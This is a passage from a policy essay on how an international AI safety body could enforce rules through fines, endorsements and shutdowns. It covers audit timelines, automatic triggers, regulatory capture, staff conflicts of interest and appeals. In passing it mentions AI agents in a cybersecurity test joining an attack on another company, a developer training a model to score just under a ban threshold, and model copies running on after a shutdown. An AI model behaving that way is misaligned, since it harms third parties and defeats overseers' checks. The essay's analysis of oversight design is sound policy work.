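| 28 August | The regulator orders the stop | |

The process takes 231 days from the first letter, though no step is unreasonably long. The fine comes in under six months, while the EU took two years to fine X.

That is still too slow. In 2026, OpenAI was preparing the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the end of June and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. If the invented company also released a major model about every four months, it would have a successor on sale by early May and another due on 3 September. By the time the regulator stopped the original model, many customers would already have replaced it.

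The company would also have got what it wanted long before then. If being early is worth $50 million a day, as in the earlier example, skipping the 60-day test earns it $3 billion, all of which it would have collected 12 days before the auditors started work. Ayres and Braithwaite describe the same problem with ordinary regulators. A company that expects to negotiate can gain by delaying compliance, so they want penalties to rise the longer it holds out.

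The body could save some time by choosing its auditors in advance and combining the first request with the warning. But to act within days, it would need to change the order of the steps. Suppose the law required the company to deposit its test records before release. The body would see on 3 January that they were missing and give the company until the 6th to produce them. If the company missed that deadline, the regulator could suspend sales on the 7th for up to 30 days while auditors investigated. The suspension would also have to cover any successor model released without the same test. The company would have gained four days instead of 60.

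This is feasible if the law allows it and the government is willing, since the order against Claude Fable 5 took effect within hours. But a mistaken 30-day suspension would cost a company like this one up to $1.5 billion, so the body shouldn't suspend a company over a missing form. If a company's plan for protecting its model weights is merely vague, and there is no sign that anyone is trying to steal them, it makes more sense to spend a few months persuading the company to improve the plan.

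### Preset triggers or discretion?

Karnofsky would let the IAIA decide which cases are urgent, because he wants it to be flexible, with no fixed rules about how to respond to particular events. One reason to agree is that nobody can list all the warning signs in advance. A rule written in 2025 would probably not have mentioned hundreds of agents in a cybersecurity test joining an attack on another company.

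The alternative is a preset trigger, such as "if the test records are missing, sales stop". It's faster, and companies know the consequences in advance. It also makes it harder for a president to ask for an exception. Ayres and Braithwaite compare automatic punishment to an army burning the bridges behind it, which shows the enemy that the army won't retreat but also prevents it from retreating when that would be wise.

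If an automatic punishment is too harsh, the people who have to apply it will find ways not to. Ayres and Braithwaite note that when the penalty for rape is death, juries that think this excessive won't convict, and that many police officers won't arrest drunk drivers who face mandatory prison. If a test score automatically led to a six-month ban, an evaluator might hesitate to report it. A developer could also train its model to score just below the score that triggers the ban. More detailed rules don't necessarily help. The 1963 treaty limiting nuclear tests was two or three pages long and the later START treaty was the size of a telephone book, but Chayes and Chayes warn that precision creates its own loopholes.

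A trigger has to be something people can check, such as a refusal to admit auditors or an agent found inside another company's system, rather than someone's estimate of the chance of human extinction. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, complained in September 2026 that a figure like 10% is a "gut vibe check", according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). Such estimates may still be a good reason to set up a safety body, but the body couldn't use one to defend an automatic stop.

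A sensible compromise would use automatic triggers to start a short stop and discretion to extend it. If the records were missing, for example, sales would stop for seven days, and a panel would then have to decide whether to extend the stop. People would be willing to apply a trigger this mild.

World trade rules show how much it matters whether a ruling takes effect by default. Under the GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the World Trade Organization, the losing country could block a ruling against it, and members authorised sanctions only once. The WTO, which replaced the GATT in 1995, adopts a ruling unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. An AI body that needed a vote for every shutdown would probably order very few.

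### The levers compared

| | Soft pressure | Endorsement | Audit-linked penalty | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power needed | None | None | A state must let the body fine companies, or do so itself | A state must be able to give orders to the developer, cloud provider or data centre |
| Information needed | Enough to convince the audience | A thorough audit, repeated for new models | Evidence that would stand up in court | Signs of serious danger, which may be incomplete |
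| Time to act | Days, once the facts are known | Months | Months or years | Hours with a law in place, otherwise months or years |
| Reversibility | The body can retract, but some people will remember only the accusation | The body can withdraw it, but recruits may already have joined | The regulator can refund the money | The model can return, but the company can't recover the lost time |
| Cost of error | An unfairly damaged reputation | People trust a careless company | A careful company pays and becomes less open | Large losses for users and the company, or a disaster if the body wrongly holds back |
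| Main way of failing | The company changes only its documents | Careless companies can pass | The company pays up or hides the violation | The government refuses, or copies of the model keep running |

A shutdown is the most severe lever, but it can be quicker than a fine because a regulator can order a temporary stop on incomplete evidence and investigate afterwards. In an emergency, a shutdown should therefore come before a fine. A private nonprofit cannot order a shutdown. Braithwaite has suggested that a weak regulator can escalate by recruiting allies, which for a nonprofit might mean taking its findings to insurers, large customers and governments.

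### Rules that suit the biggest companies

A body that could stop a competitor's product would be very useful to anyone who controlled it. Economists call a regulator "captured" when it serves the industry it is supposed to regulate. Ayres and Braithwaite warn that the cooperation they recommend makes capture more likely, because inspectors and managers who solve problems together may come to think alike.

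Gomez thinks the largest AI companies are already trying to set the standard for everyone else. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the US government to relax competition law so that AI companies could work together on safety. Gomez told a conference in Montreal that a few companies in Silicon Valley shouldn't set the standard and "pull up the ladder behind them". The French finance minister, Roland Lescure, similarly said that a slowdown would let the leading companies stay in front. Both men have a stake in the matter, because Gomez runs a smaller competitor and France has its own developer, Mistral AI.

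They could be right anyway, because the rules might drive out small companies even if everyone who wrote them meant well. Suppose the required tests and audits cost $20 million a year. That is 0.04% of turnover for a company with a turnover of $50 billion, but 10% for one with $200 million. The body could reduce this effect by paying for the audits from a levy on turnover. It could also spare small companies some of the paperwork, but not the tests, because a small company's model can be just as dangerous.

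Large companies could also write rules that are too weak. Chayes and Chayes mention that the members of an international whaling agreement fully obeyed its catch limits, and the whale population crashed because the limits were too high. Similarly, AI companies might all pass a test that misses the dangerous models.

Ayres and Braithwaite propose that each company write its own rules, which a public authority must approve and can enforce. This uses companies' expertise without letting them set the standard alone. A small developer could propose tests that suit its models instead of copying OpenAI's. If the authority had enough experts to recognise a weak proposal, requiring approval would also stop companies from benefiting by promising little, as they can in California.

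Ayres and Braithwaite's main protection against capture is a public-interest group that would see the same information as the regulator, take part in negotiations and be able to sue if the regulator didn't enforce the law. In AI, such a group would need strict confidentiality rules, because it might learn how to get past a model's safeguards and developers would worry about leaks to competitors. The group could itself be captured, or could oppose AI so strongly that it objected to every release. Letting other groups compete for the role every few years might help.

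### Staff who move between the body and companies

The body would have to hire people who have worked at AI companies, because few others understand how frontier models are trained. Many would later go back, and an evaluator who hopes to work at Anthropic may be reluctant to criticise it.

Research on other regulators is mixed. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia found that credit-rating analysts gave better ratings to their future employers shortly before joining them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined law firms had generally been tougher, perhaps because winning cases showed their skill. These findings suggest that the danger is greatest when an official can do a favour for a particular employer, as an evaluator can.

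Rules aimed at that situation would be better than a general ban. The body could forbid evaluators from assessing a former employer for two years, or from joining a company within a year of assessing it. It should also make them sell their shares in AI companies, which for some recruits are worth millions. A five-year ban on all industry work would prevent more conflicts, but it might leave the body without anyone who knew how to do the job.

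### Political use of a stop

Governments may misuse a shutdown more readily than companies can, and it was reasonable to suspect that the Fable 5 order was such a misuse. An international body would involve more governments, but some would have their own developers, which would gain customers if a rival's model was unavailable for a month.

The body could make this harder by running the same test on comparable models before it singles one out. Anthropic ran that comparison itself after the Fable order, but a neutral body's results would have been more convincing. The body should also publish its reasons and say what the company must do to get the order lifted, but keep secret any details that would help an attacker. Governments with a competing developer could give evidence but not vote, although the United States and China are unlikely to accept that.

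### Appeals, expiry dates and a separate judge

A company that thinks a shutdown order is wrong needs a way to challenge it quickly. If the appeal suspends the order, a dangerous model stays available until the appeal is decided. If the order stays in force, a careful company may lose a lot of money before it wins.

American aviation law has a good way to check emergency powers. The Federal Aviation Administration can revoke a pilot's licence with immediate effect in an emergency. The pilot then has 48 hours to ask a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, to review whether there is an emergency. The board must decide within five days, and if it finds no emergency, the pilot can keep flying during the appeal. It has 60 days to decide the full appeal. An AI body could use a similar two-stage process, although reviewers might need more than five days to judge an unfamiliar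 model.

The appeal court also has to be able to meet. The United States blocked new appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body until, in December 2019, it had too few judges left to hear cases. After that, a country that lost a case could often avoid a binding result by appealing, because no one could hear the appeal. The founding agreement of an AI body should therefore specify who takes over if governments fail to appoint judges.

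Emergency orders should also expire. When an American federal judge issues a restraining order without hearing the other side, it normally lasts at most 14 days and can be extended once for the same period, or for longer if the other side agrees. A stop on a model could work similarly, so that the body has to return with better evidence and the company doesn't have to prove its model harmless. But expiry dates achieve little if renewal becomes automatic. The US national emergency over Iran has to be renewed every year, and presidents have been renewing it since 1979. People who had no part in the original decision should therefore decide whether to extend a stop.

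For the same reason, auditors shouldn't decide on the punishment. After eight weeks of looking for faults, an auditor may find it hard to accept that there is nothing serious to report. The European Commission both investigates and fines developers, and the Court of Justice corrects any mistakes afterwards. That may be too slow when a developer has been ordered to stop. In an AI body, auditors could report the facts, a separate panel could recommend a stop, and judges outside the body could hear the appeal. Because few experts are available, the panel would probably include people who had worked with the auditors. At least some members should therefore come from other fields, such as aviation or medicine.

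These protections all help companies that the body has treated too harshly. People who might be harmed by a model usually have no equivalent way to complain that the body has done too little, and a body that hears appeals only from companies will gradually become more cautious about stopping them. When the body decides not to act on an alarm, member states and public-interest groups should therefore be able to demand a written explanation and ask the same judges to review the decision.
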